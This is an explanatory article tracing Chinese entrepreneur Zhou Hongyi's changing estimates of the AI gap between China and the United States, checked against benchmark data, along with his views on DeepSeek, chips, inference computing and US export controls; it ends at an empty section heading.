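# Zhou Hongyi on the AI gap between China and the United States

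## Who is Zhou Hongyi, and how far behind did Zhou say China was before DeepSeek?

Zhou Hongyi (born 1970) is a Chinese internet entrepreneur and the chairman of 360 Security Technology (formerly Qihoo 360, usually called 360), a Beijing cybersecurity company he co-founded in 2005. The company became known for its antivirus software and web browser. Since 2023 it has also built large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. In February 2023, three months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Zhou began publicly estimating how far Chinese models trail American ones, and he has kept revising his estimates. That May, he told 张 and 杨, in *环球时报专访AI业内人士*, that he seemed to have become a spokesman for GPT, OpenAI's series of models, and an evangelist for AI. The first run of estimates ends in January 2025, when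 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and changed the discussion.

The state-run newspaper Global Times introduced Zhou as a member of the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each year alongside the national legislature (*Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US*, 2024). In November 2024 he became chairman of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, which holds a yearly summit in the town of Wuzhen. 任 and 杨 noted that no other entrepreneur had won such a chairmanship (*360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, 2024).

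Zhou has a direct commercial interest in the subject. 360 put its own model into its search engine in the spring of 2023, and World Internet Conference's *360 Group* (2023) records Zhou's view that the untapped Chinese market lay in selling AI services to small and medium-sized businesses. In August 2026, Zhou wrote to all staff that 360 was going "All in Agent", according to DoNews' *周鸿祎*, a page that collects news about him. Agents are models with tools that let them carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

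360 is also under US sanctions. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) put Qihoo 360 on its trade blacklist, effective 5 June 2020, citing a significant risk that the company would become involved in procuring goods and technology for military use in China. Anyone supplying 360 with an item covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the bureau refuses by default. 360 complained at the time that Washington was "politicising business", NDTV reported. An undated copy of the US government's screening list at OpenSanctions' *Qihoo 360 Technology Co. Ltd* still shows the entry, with no end date. In June 2026 the Pentagon named 360 among companies with ties to China's military, according to a summary of the notice in PolicyRisk's *Pentagon Flags Qihoo 360 and UAV Firms as China Military Ties* (2026).

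These positions give Zhou reasons both to overstate and to understate the gap. Zhou's company sells Chinese models, so it benefits if customers think they are nearly as good as American ones. As an adviser who wants the state to back AI, Zhou benefits if the gap looks serious and closable. The company also cannot freely buy American technology, which gives Zhou a stake in arguments about export controls. Much of the record consists of short, translated quotations from Chinese state newspapers. The estimates are useful because Zhou gave them often and in numbers, but they need to be checked against those of someone with no product to sell.

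### Two meanings of "gap"

"Two years behind" can mean two things. One is the time a follower needs to match a particular model. If a Chinese company matches an American model fourteen months after its release, the fixed-target gap for that model was fourteen months, and it is then permanently closed.

The other quantity, the moving-frontier gap, compares the follower with the best model in existence at each date, as the leader also advances. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it from its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score per model. For every day since early 2023, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and finds the last date when the leading American model scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap is the number of days between the two dates. It grows by a day for each day without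 a better Chinese model and shrinks when a Chinese release matches a more recent American one.

A country can match one existing AI model after another and still remain the same number of months behind the leader. Zhou seldom said whether he meant the gap with a particular model or the gap with the leader, so it matters exactly what he was comparing each time.

### The estimates in order

Zhou's earliest estimate was imprecise. On 23 February 2023, Shi (2023) reported in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years* that Zhou had told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that the gap between Chinese companies and giants such as Microsoft and Google was not as large as people imagined, and that China would hopefully have world-leading capabilities in ChatGPT-like chatbots within two to three years. Taken literally, this meant he hoped China would reach the advancing frontier between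 February 2025 and February 2026. On Epoch's index, every frontier model up to December 2025 was American. However, "world-leading" may have meant only being among the leaders, which is much easier to achieve.

On 25 March 2023, eleven days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Zhou said that Chinese language models were two to three years behind it. He was speaking at the China Development Forum, which a research centre of China's cabinet hosts. China Banking News also reported that he was optimistic because the technical direction of GPT was clear and there was no insurmountable barrier.

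On 30 March Zhou gave a single figure of two years instead of a range, in a post on the social network Weibo answering an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Three newspapers worded the remark slightly differently. Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause* reports him saying that China was two years away from "where GPT-4 currently is". Global Times' *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) says Chinese companies "should take about two years to reach GPT-4 levels". Liu's *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry* (2023) puts them two years behind GPT-4's level. The first two versions show that Zhou meant the time needed to reach GPT-4 as it stood that month.

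The difference between "two to three" years and "two" should be given little weight, since both figures were in use within about a week and no report mentions a reason for preferring one. 360 also demonstrated its own chatbot in late March, and it repeatedly gave wrong answers on stage. Lv (2023), in *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0*, recalled Zhou saying at the demonstration that Chinese models were two to three years behind GPT-4. In May, at a congress in Tianjin, he stressed the importance of catching up and expressed confidence that China could, but Ma (2023), in *Quotes from tech biz leaders at 7th WIC*, recorded no estimate of the gap.

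Zhou withdrew the estimate on 13 June 2023, when 360 launched a new version of its model, Zhinao, or Smart Brain. Li reported in *360 releases Smart Brain* that Zhou recalled having put ChatGPT two years ahead of Chinese models and said, "now I want to take back that statement". Zhou said Chinese models had caught up in many aspects with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and were closing on GPT-4 far faster than expected. Lv reported the claim without limiting it to certain aspects, saying that Chinese models were already on a par with GPT-3.5.

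Zhou's retraction is less exact than it sounds. In March he had applied the two-year figure to GPT-4, but in June he applied it to "ChatGPT", which by then ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. He gave no new figure for GPT-4. The more modest half of his claim, about GPT-3.5, has some later outside support. In December 2023 Dou Dejing, an adjunct professor at Tsinghua University, said that the best Chinese models had reached the level of GPT-3.5, according to Global Times' *Technical gap between China's AI large models with GPT-4 is narrowing* (2023). This is consistent with what Zhou said in June but doesn't show that it was already true then.

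This was Zhou's most optimistic revision of the period, and he made it at the launch of a product whose standing depended on his assessment. 360's shares closed about 5.5 per cent higher that day and lost some of the gain the next morning. The reports do not show that the launch influenced his assessment, but he was rating a group of models that included his own, and neither report mentions any test results supporting the rating.

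On 17 October 2023 Robin Li, the founder of the search company Baidu, said that Baidu's Ernie model had caught up with GPT-4. Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023) reported the claim. Some three weeks later, at the Wuzhen summit, Zhou again gave a number, and a fairly sober one, putting the technological gap between Chinese firms and OpenAI at "one to one and half years". Global Times' *ChatGPT leads Chinese firms by 1-1.5 years, but inferior in application innovation* (2023) also reported his view that China could do more than OpenAI in finding uses for the technology. Zhou had again changed what he was comparing China with, this time from one model to a company, and OpenAI had presented an improved GPT-4 only the week before. If he meant that Chinese firms reach OpenAI's level twelve to eighteen months after OpenAI does, this was his most accurate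 estimate in these two years, since the delay for GPT-4 turned out to be fourteen months.

In February 2024, after OpenAI presented Sora, a model that makes videos from written prompts, Zhou told Global Times that China could narrow the gap within one or two years, which moved the upper end of his range back up. He thought China might find it difficult "for now" to build a general-purpose model better than GPT-4, but that beating GPT-4 in particular fields was entirely possible. According to Epoch, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 three months later.

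Zhou's later statements gave no figures for the gap. At the next Wuzhen summit, in November 2024, he said that the gap with the United States was not as wide as people commonly thought. Zheng (2024) reported in *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path* that Zhou saw computing power as the main shortfall and advised most companies to build specialised models. He told 任 and 杨 at the same summit that China's model industry already ranked among the world's leaders, though it had limits in chips and data.

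The last statement from this period is a speech Zhou gave on 12 January 2025, eight days before DeepSeek released R1, to alumni of Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he had studied. According to Huanqiu's *周鸿祎西安交大校友会演讲*, he said the gap was narrowing because developers abroad had run into obstacles on the way to superintelligent AI. That explanation looks weak in hindsight, because the American frontier was speeding up at the time. Epoch AI finds that its index rose by 14 points a year after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. But Zhou had noticed the change of method. He said in the same speech that question-and-answer systems such as GPT were close to their limit and that slow, step-by-step reasoning was the new direction.

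Zhou's estimate of the gap fell from two or three years to two, then disappeared. It came back as one to one and a half years and widened to one or two, before Zhou replaced it with a comparison to what other people believed. The estimates trend downward, but they are too uneven, and cover too many different things, to be read as a series of measurements.

### Choosing the direction and following it

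In a February 2024 interview, Zhou argued that the main difference between the two countries lay in "determining the technical direction". His example was the transformer, the neural-network design on which OpenAI built its models. Google researchers had published the design in 2017, so Chinese engineers also had access to it, which fits his claim that the American advantage came from choosing the right direction rather than from secret knowledge. Zhou said Chinese companies learn very fast once someone has shown which direction works, especially when competitors release their code or publish papers. Because transformers and Sora are essentially software, he thought one to two years should be enough to close such a gap.

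He illustrated the point with electric cars. Japanese industry had backed hydrogen, Toyota had chosen hybrids, and Tesla had chosen cars that run only on batteries. The Chinese manufacturer BYD was not the first to make Tesla's choice, but after years of development it now had a chance to outsell Tesla.

Zhou told Global Times that "only by recognizing the gap can we know how to catch up," and that Chinese companies should not think every day that they are far ahead. He said he had always insisted on acknowledging the gap, and his earlier statements mostly support that. Even in June 2023, when he withdrew the two-year figure, he described Chinese models as chasing GPT-4.

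The car analogy is weaker than it looks because battery cars remained the same kind of product while BYD caught up. In AI, the leaders have kept changing the target, as they did with Sora and with the reasoning models of September 2024. If American companies keep choosing the direction and Chinese companies keep following quickly, China will match each advance but remain behind the newest one. Zhou offered his diagnosis as grounds for confidence, but it implies that China will always be a little behind unless Chinese companies begin to choose directions themselves.

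Zhou's fast follower depends on published papers and code, but Epoch notes that the leading American models have stayed closed. Even so, Chinese developers have not fallen far behind. Either enough information gets out by other routes, or Chinese teams do more original work than Zhou's diagnosis suggests.

Zhou had not always explained the gap this way. In May 2023 he told 张 and 杨 that he would like to ask ChatGPT's creators why they had persisted when the market responded poorly to GPT-1 and GPT-2, a question that already points towards his later emphasis on direction. He also wanted to ask how OpenAI had trained the step from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with only 100,000 questions, when many companies had used millions and got worse results. He suspected that this was OpenAI's most important secret. In another 2023 interview, which survives in a rough machine translation as Adminso's *Dialogue with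 Zhou Hongyi*, he attributed the gap with GPT-4 to training data and training methods, and ruled out algorithms. By November 2024 he considered computing power the main cause. These explanations can all be partly true, but they imply different remedies, since reading American papers would not fix a shortage of chips.

### Testing "two years behind GPT-4"

The estimate of 30 March 2023 is the easiest to check because it specifies one model and one period. Zhou said Chinese companies needed two years to reach GPT-4, which would have been around March 2025. Epoch AI dates the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 to May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release. If Zhou meant GPT-4 as a fixed target, as the wording suggests, the estimate was too pessimistic by about ten months, and the "two to three years" of 25 March was too pessimistic by ten months to nearly two years. On this reading, the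 gap Zhou described had closed by the end of May 2024.

In March 2025, China was at most roughly half a year behind the United States, judging by Epoch's data on the frontier. DeepSeek's R1 scores about 139 on Epoch's index, which places it between two OpenAI models that had set the American frontier in the preceding months. These were o1-mini, released in September 2024 with a score of about 137, and o1, released that December with about 143. If China had been two years behind, its best model would have been about as good as GPT-4, which was the American frontier in March 2023 and scores 126.

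So the two-year figure was too high in either sense, and by a wider margin for the moving frontier. But the gap with that frontier had not closed. From 2023 to the end of 2025 it ranged from four to fourteen months and averaged seven, and no Chinese model took the lead. In the summer of 2024, the same data could support both the claim that China had caught up with GPT-4 and the claim that it was still behind the frontier.

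The May 2024 date is approximate. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-4 runs from about 119 to 130 points, so a slightly different set of tests could move the date by some months. The index also covers only models that companies have made available for testing. The day after Sora appeared, Zhou suspected that OpenAI had "secret weapons" it had not released. If he was right, the gap between the laboratories was larger than any comparison of public models can show.

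## What changed with DeepSeek, and how large does Zhou say the gap is now?

DeepSeek's R1 model changed Zhou's tone. He took it as proof that China was catching up fast, but he has not put the gap in months or years in any known statement since then.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that a hedge fund founder set up in 2023, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. The Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter that DeepSeek had added this ability to its earlier model, V3, through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's o1 already worked similarly, but OpenAI had kept the model and its methods closed. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a detailed technical report.

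The low cost surprised people as much as the quality. According to Xinmin (2025), DeepSeek put its training cost at only 5.58 million dollars, whereas OpenAI had spent more than 100 million on GPT-4o. But DeepSeek's figure is for V3, not R1, and excludes earlier research, so a newcomer would have had to spend far more. Investors were still alarmed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its market value, and the Nasdaq index fell 3 per cent on 27 January (Lim, 2025, *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model*).

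R1 was close to o1 but did not match it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On DeepSeek's r1*, judged its output slightly below o1's, and further behind o1 Pro and the then unreleased o3. Epoch AI's index also ranks R1 below o1.

On 26 January the Chinese venture capital firm Shixiang held a closed discussion with dozens of researchers, investors and other insiders. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated a summary in *DeepSeek*. The participants concluded that China was three to nine months behind, rather than the two years outsiders had believed. Zhou had also put the gap at two years in March 2023. The participants thought DeepSeek had moved quickly because reasoning was a comparatively easy field to catch up in, and because a follower needs only about a tenth of the computing power of the pioneer, which has to train many models to find out what works.

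### What Zhou thought DeepSeek had proved

Zhou's first reaction was combative. By 28 January he had told the news outlet Jiemian that DeepSeek would be a key player in a Chinese "Avengers Team" that would counter American dominance in AI, Schneider and colleagues noted. His tone was quite different on 6 February, after several US government agencies had banned DeepSeek. In a video, he called it misleading to treat the competition between the two countries as a closed-source rivalry when DeepSeek had published its model. He also urged people to look beyond national pride, according to Global Times' *US' ban on DeepSeek shows ignorance of technology* (2025). Zhou did not address the size of the gap in either statement.

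Zhou gave his fullest assessment on 25 February, in a lecture to about 3,000 students and entrepreneurs at Tsinghua University and online. 古 (2025), in *周鸿祎受邀到清华授课 解读DeepSeek如何重塑全球AI格局*, reported that Zhou reviewed ten forecasts he had made before R1 appeared, including a rapid narrowing of the gap with the United States, and said that R1 had confirmed them. He called R1 a different species from GPT-4o. Developers had been improving models mainly by adding data and computing power, an approach he thought was reaching its limits. He believed R1 had overcome those limits and shown the way to artificial general intelligence.

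Zhou conceded that o1 came first and used the same approach. He still considered R1 the milestone, because OpenAI charged for o1 and kept its technology secret, so fewer people used it. He said that R1 had won 100 million users in seven days without advertising, and that ordinary Chinese people now used more advanced AI tools than Americans did, and used them more widely. The news service Cailianshe counted 22.15 million daily users within 20 days of the launch. Both numbers can be right, since many people try an app once, but the daily figure is a better measure of regular use.

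The gap did narrow as forecast, because DeepSeek worked out within months how to do something similar to a new method OpenAI had found. The obstacles abroad that Zhou had cited in January were not the cause.

Zhou went further in *2025 a crucial year for AI applications* (2025), an article for China Daily on 6 March, during China's annual political meetings. He wrote that innovators such as DeepSeek were "pioneering a new direction for AI", and that the breakthrough narrowed the gap in capabilities and dispelled concerns over chip limitations. But OpenAI had chosen this direction, as Zhou had acknowledged at Tsinghua nine days before. This matters because a year earlier he had said that the main difference between the countries lay in choosing the technical direction, so if DeepSeek had chosen it, the main American advantage would be gone. DeepSeek followed that direction, but it found a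 working method without seeing OpenAI's and then published it, which is more than the fast learning from published papers and code that Zhou had described in 2024.

R1 also changed Zhou's commercial position. 360 offered the model in its own product, Nano AI, which Zhou recommended to the Tsinghua audience as a better experience than DeepSeek's official version. 360 could now profit from the best Chinese model without having trained it, so it gained directly from the enthusiasm for DeepSeek.

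### Testing the forecast of February 2024

In February 2024 Zhou told Global Times that China could narrow the gap within one or two years. At the time, no Chinese model had matched GPT-4, which was eleven months old. R1 appeared four months after OpenAI presented its first reasoning models, and it scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than one of them, o1-mini. By this rough measure, the time China took to match a leading American model had fallen from at least eleven months to about four, and Zhou's forecast came true in less than a year.

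The forecast was easy to fulfil, however, because almost any progress counts as narrowing the gap. If Zhou meant that China would catch up completely, he was wrong about language models, where American companies kept the lead.

Zhou has a better case in video, where Chinese developers did roughly what he had expected. He made the forecast a week after OpenAI presented Sora, and by December 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance's Seedance models were among the world's best video generators, according to *美国大模型为何再度领先？* by the AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026).

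### How other Chinese AI leaders saw the gap

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the AI company 01.AI, said in March 2025 that China had been six to nine months behind and was now about three months behind in some core technologies. He thought it was ahead in others, such as infrastructure software engineering, according to Reuters' *China's AI gap with US shrinks to three months with DeepSeek* (2025). His three-month estimate, which covered only certain areas, was at the optimistic end of what the evidence allowed. Epoch's data for that month put China at most roughly half a year behind. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have 'narrowed' AI gap with U.S.* (Lim, 2025) reports a much more cautious view from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which set only an upper limit, calling it unrealistic to expect an American lead of more than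 a year or two.

Like Zhou, Lee stood to gain when customers trusted Chinese models. He called it "courageous" for start-ups to keep investing in their own models and said 01.AI would focus on practical applications, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to three months*.

Two people building such models were more pessimistic in January 2026. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American companies within three to five years at no more than 20 per cent. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap might be widening. Both had reason to praise Chinese models, so their caution deserves some weight, although developers who want more chips can also gain from sounding worried.

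Lin's warning and Zhou's optimism are compatible, since a fast follower may never overtake the leader. Tang's warning is harder to reconcile with Zhou's view, and the evidence from 2026 supports Tang at some times of the year and Zhou at others.

### From "first tier" to its threshold

In March 2026 Zhou placed DeepSeek and Qwen in the international first tier and called base models, the general-purpose models that companies build products on, good enough. That same month, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in *Two Loops* (2026) that Chinese laboratories had narrowed the performance gap with the leading Western models and were innovating close to the frontier despite limited computing power. It credited them with advances in design and training that had become industry standards.

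A model may be "good enough" to handle a company's paperwork and still be a year behind the best one. In July Zhou moved further away from comparing ability. He said at the World AI Conference that Chinese AI had a cost advantage of four to eight times and was using it to compete for pricing power worldwide, according to 新浪网's *54岁360创始人周鸿祎* (2026).

His most recent assessment comes from *周鸿祎谈AI* (Liu Xiangming, 2026), a long interview of 14 October 2026 with Liu, a co-founder of the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. Zhou said that Chinese models had advanced rapidly, had "at least" reached the threshold of the world's first tier, and now felt usable for agents and programming. In March he had put two Chinese developers inside that tier. The new wording is literally a step down, but it is weak evidence that he had become less confident, because "at least" makes the threshold a minimum and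 he was now speaking of Chinese models in general.

According to Liu's introduction, Zhou also thinks that the gap in algorithms is narrowing and that computing power is the choke point. This is the outlet's paraphrase, and it too contains no figure.

Zhou credited the progress to engineering breakthroughs and to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He was unusually frank in mentioning distillation, since American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing it without permission. Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and in September it reported similar activity on a larger scale. The Chinese companies have not confirmed all the details, Qi notes, and nobody outside them can say how much their models gained. If distillation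 contributed a lot, China's rapid progress depends partly on access to the models it is trying to match, and American companies can restrict that access.

In the same interview, Zhou said 360 would not compete in base models and would focus on agent platforms and AI security. He therefore no longer has a leading model of his own to promote. But a company that builds agents on other developers' models still benefits if customers believe those models are good enough.

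### The gap in late 2026

Until October, the published measures increasingly supported Zhou's view. Bloomberg's research arm calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported these figures and added that GLM-5.2, from Tang Jie's company Zhipu, had reached first place in a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model programs largely on its own. This supports Zhou's remark that Chinese models had become usable for such work. On 9 October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

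By early December, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had no Chinese model in its top ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 62 each. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47, which is 28 per cent below the leader.

The measured gap grew from 3 to 28 per cent in two months because Artificial Analysis changed its tests at the end of October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more questions that it keeps private. On the previous version, the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer, because what matters now is whether a model can complete complex work on its own, and suspects that older tests hid part of the American lead. There is good reason to agree, because when the best models all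 score near the maximum on a test, the percentage gaps between them shrink even if their abilities remain far apart. Developers also cannot prepare a model for the private questions.

Zhou's phrase "threshold of the first tier" is consistent even with this result, mainly because it is so vague. Moonshot's model is in twelfth place, near the top ten, and Moonshot ranks higher than that among developers because three American companies hold most of the places above it with several models each. But the phrase would have misled a reader who took it to mean that Chinese models were nearly as good as the best American ones.

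Percentages cannot be converted directly into time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four months behind the American frontier, according to an undated Tom's Hardware article, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch's long-run average lag for the best Chinese models is about seven months. That average describes past years and may be too low for December 2026 if the new tests are a better guide than the old ones. Even so, both figures are well below Zhou's last estimate of the gap itself, which he put at 12 to 18 months in November 2023.

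Each month of lag may also matter more than it used to. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The estimate is uncertain, but METR thought the main cause was probably Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. At that speed, being seven months behind Anthropic means a gap in ability almost twice as large as it would have meant earlier.

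In October Zhou had explained such claims differently. He told Liu that American talk of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, was partly a response to China's progress, and that American companies were using new models and test scores to suggest that they were still ahead. He accepted that the talk also revealed some real advances. METR's estimate, published the following month, suggests that these advances were larger than he allowed. Qi argues that if American companies block distillation while their own models speed up their research, the gap could become a lasting difference in the pace of development, but he cautions that there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened.

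## What does Zhou say about chips, computing power and export controls?

Zhou has called computing power China's main weakness in AI since November 2024, except during a period of confidence after DeepSeek released R1. To address this weakness, he first advised companies to build models that need less computing power. In 2026 he began to argue that China could gain ground in the chips that run finished models, while still needing American chips to train new models.

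US export controls ban the sale to China of the most advanced chips and the technology for making them, as Tech Policy Press' *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips* explains. Chinese AI companies therefore cannot freely buy Nvidia's best processors, and Chinese chipmakers cannot freely buy the equipment they would need to match them.

### November 2024: use less computing power

At the Wuzhen summit, Zhou blamed China's shortfall in computing power on constraints in chip technology, as Zheng reported. He thought that only giants such as Alibaba and Baidu needed to build general-purpose models, and that everyone else could build specialised ones, which customers could run on one or two graphics cards, the processors that do most AI computing. In his interview with 任 and 杨, he described this approach as playing to China's strengths.

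Reporting from that year supports the diagnosis. In the same week, *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI Product* (Gao and Wu, 2024) described how American restrictions were holding back Huawei, the telecommunications company whose Ascend processors are China's best-known alternative to Nvidia's. Five months earlier, Chinese AI companies were reportedly rationing their services because they lacked chips (Lim, 2024, *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services*). The shortage was therefore already affecting companies that ran models as well as those that trained them.

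Zhou sounded much less worried in March 2025, when he wrote in China Daily that DeepSeek's breakthrough had dispelled concerns over chip limitations. DeepSeek's R1 model had shown that a follower could achieve a lot with limited hardware, but it did not increase China's supply. By October 2026 Zhou was again calling computing power the bottleneck.

### March 2026: gain ground in running models

Zhou made a more ambitious argument in March 2026, when he also called base models good enough. The argument depends on the difference between training compute, the computing power used to build a model, and inference compute, the computing power used to run the finished model for users.

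Zhou expected inference, or running models, to account for a growing share of the computing power China needs. If base models are already good enough for most purposes, he reasoned, companies do not have to keep training new ones, and their need for training compute levels off. Meanwhile, agents increase the demand for inference, because an agent calls its model repeatedly as it plans a task, uses its tools and checks the results, whereas a chatbot usually answers a question in one go.

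Nvidia's general-purpose processors can handle training, inference (running finished models) and much else, but a chip that only has to do inference can be simpler. Zhou concluded that China could gain ground in inference chips. He accepted that it would take time to match Nvidia's B200, a powerful data-centre chip, and to displace CUDA, the software platform that most AI developers use to program Nvidia's chips. He also claimed that China's many uses for AI could offset its weaker chips.

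The part about inference is well supported. Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research institute told Cui Shuang (2026), in *DeepSeek再开源*, that a model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so engineers can tune the software closely to one kind of chip. In June, Xie Zefeng (2026) wrote in *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* that Chinese AI chips were already being used mainly for inference and only marginally for training. He mentioned a plan by Doubao, ByteDance's AI app, to buy 50,000 inference chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX.

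However, the American ban on chipmaking technology applies whether a Chinese manufacturer wants to produce training chips or inference chips, so the simpler design of inference chips eases the supply problem but does not remove it. Zhou's proposed remedy, finding more uses for AI, does not solve it either. New uses can bring in revenue and make a modest model valuable, but each one also needs inference compute, which increases demand for the chips that China lacks.

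Zhou's premise about training is even weaker. Existing models may be good enough for most companies, but American companies keep training better ones, so a country that wants to keep up with the frontier has to keep training too.

### October 2026: train on American chips for now

In October, Zhou advised Chinese companies to borrow American "advanced weapons" for training as a transitional measure and to use Chinese chips for inference, according to Liu's introduction to their interview. Zhou thought that Chinese computing power was improving quickly but that the total amount was still clearly below what the leading companies abroad had.

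This is hard to reconcile with what he had said in March. If companies no longer needed to train repeatedly, the shortage would mostly affect inference, where he expected Chinese chips to do well, and there would be little reason to borrow American ones. Both positions can hold only if a few Chinese developers keep training base models for everyone else. Those developers would still need the best chips they can get, and the whole country would depend on their access to them.

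Training and inference also overlap more than Zhou's division suggests. In reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, the model has to produce a great many answers during training, and producing them is inference. Good inference chips could therefore do part of the work of training, which helps Zhou's case, but the overlap also means that more training now requires more inference compute.

According to Tech Policy Press, Chinese companies could get American computing power by smuggling chips through shell companies, drawing on stockpiles from before the controls, or using cloud computing, which the earlier bans did not restrict. Cloud computing lets a Chinese developer rent time on Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad without importing them.

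Washington restricted that last route five weeks after Zhou's interview appeared. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Zhou's transitional measure now depends much more on American permission, and the rule's effect will depend on how many licences the US government grants.

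Moonshot, which makes the best-ranked Chinese model, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company short of chips has an interest in saying so, but the estimate still supports Zhou's October statement over his March one, because a delay in training new models would hardly matter if the existing ones were good enough.

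360 is on the US trade blacklist, which puts it in a worse position than most of the companies Zhou was advising. On 23 October, Zhou warned against "rented" AI, in which someone else controls the models, the computing power and the platform. He compared it to relying on a tap that another person can turn off, according to The Paper's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek开源* (2026). He was talking about businesses and their software suppliers, but the comparison also fits a Chinese laboratory that trains its models on rented American chips.

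Zhou told Liu that American AI companies were publicising safety problems partly to get their government to sanction China more harshly and slow down its open-source models. He compared them to nuclear powers that are eager for non-proliferation once they have the bomb. He said that Americans disagreed among themselves, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the alarm because everyone buys his chips. The November rule was the sort of measure Zhou said these companies wanted, but it is not evidence of their motives. Zhou also accepted in the same interview that loss of control over AI was a real problem.

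### December 2026: DeepSeek on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek soon provided the best evidence so far for the inference half of Zhou's argument. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, reported that its V4 model had come out in April with "full support" from Huawei's chips. On 1 December the company announced on its WeChat account that it was publishing the Ascend version of DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. Lian Run (2026), in *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, reported DeepSeek's claim that the system was in the world's first tier for response speed and economy and already handled large numbers of real users.

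In a video two days later, Zhou said that China could support world-class AI services before its chips fully matched Nvidia's, according to Ifeng's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek与华为联手* (2026). On some measures of inference, a single Ascend card reached only 30 to 40 per cent of the performance of the Nvidia platform used for comparison, but the median wait for the start of an answer differed by only 72 milliseconds. Each Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. Zhou stressed that these results came from real traffic, not a laboratory test.

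According to ITBear's *周鸿祎谈DeepSeek昇腾推理优化与生态建设* (2026), Zhou set three tests for a Chinese AI chip in the video: whether it works at all, whether it works well, and whether it can create commercial value. He thought DeepSeek's figures offered a first answer to the third.

#### How caching multiplies the output

Much of the savings comes from caching, which stores results so the system does not have to compute them again. Zhou gave the example of a user who uploads a 300-page book and asks ten questions about it. With a cache, the model processes the book once and then handles only the new questions, instead of processing the whole book ten times.

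DeepSeek found 97.2 per cent of its input already in the cache, which left 2.8 per cent to compute. If reused input takes no computing, the same amount of computing handles about 36 times (1/0.028) as much input as it would without the cache. This fits the gain of more than 35 times that Zhou cited. DeepSeek's own figures, in Ifeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), are 26,030 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) per second per card without the cache and 929,600 with it.

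Dividing 26,030 by 0.028 gives almost exactly 929,600, so the higher figure appears to have been calculated from the hit rate, not measured separately. It fairly describes how much input a card can serve, but it depends heavily on what users do. At a hit rate of 90 per cent, the same card would see only a tenfold gain.

The average input was about 98,400 tokens, consistent with users working with long documents or agents that carry a long history. With the cache, only about 2,800 of those tokens needed fresh processing. At the published speed, one card can process those in about a tenth of a second, compared with nearly four seconds for the whole input.

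Caching does not close the gap with Nvidia, however, because a company can also cache results on Nvidia's chips. Software tuning is not a Chinese advantage either. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked V4's performance on hardware from Huawei, Nvidia and AMD and reported a hundredfold improvement within 26 days. Zhou is right that Chinese engineers can get far more out of the chips they have, but engineers with better chips can do the same.

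#### Response time, revenue and profit

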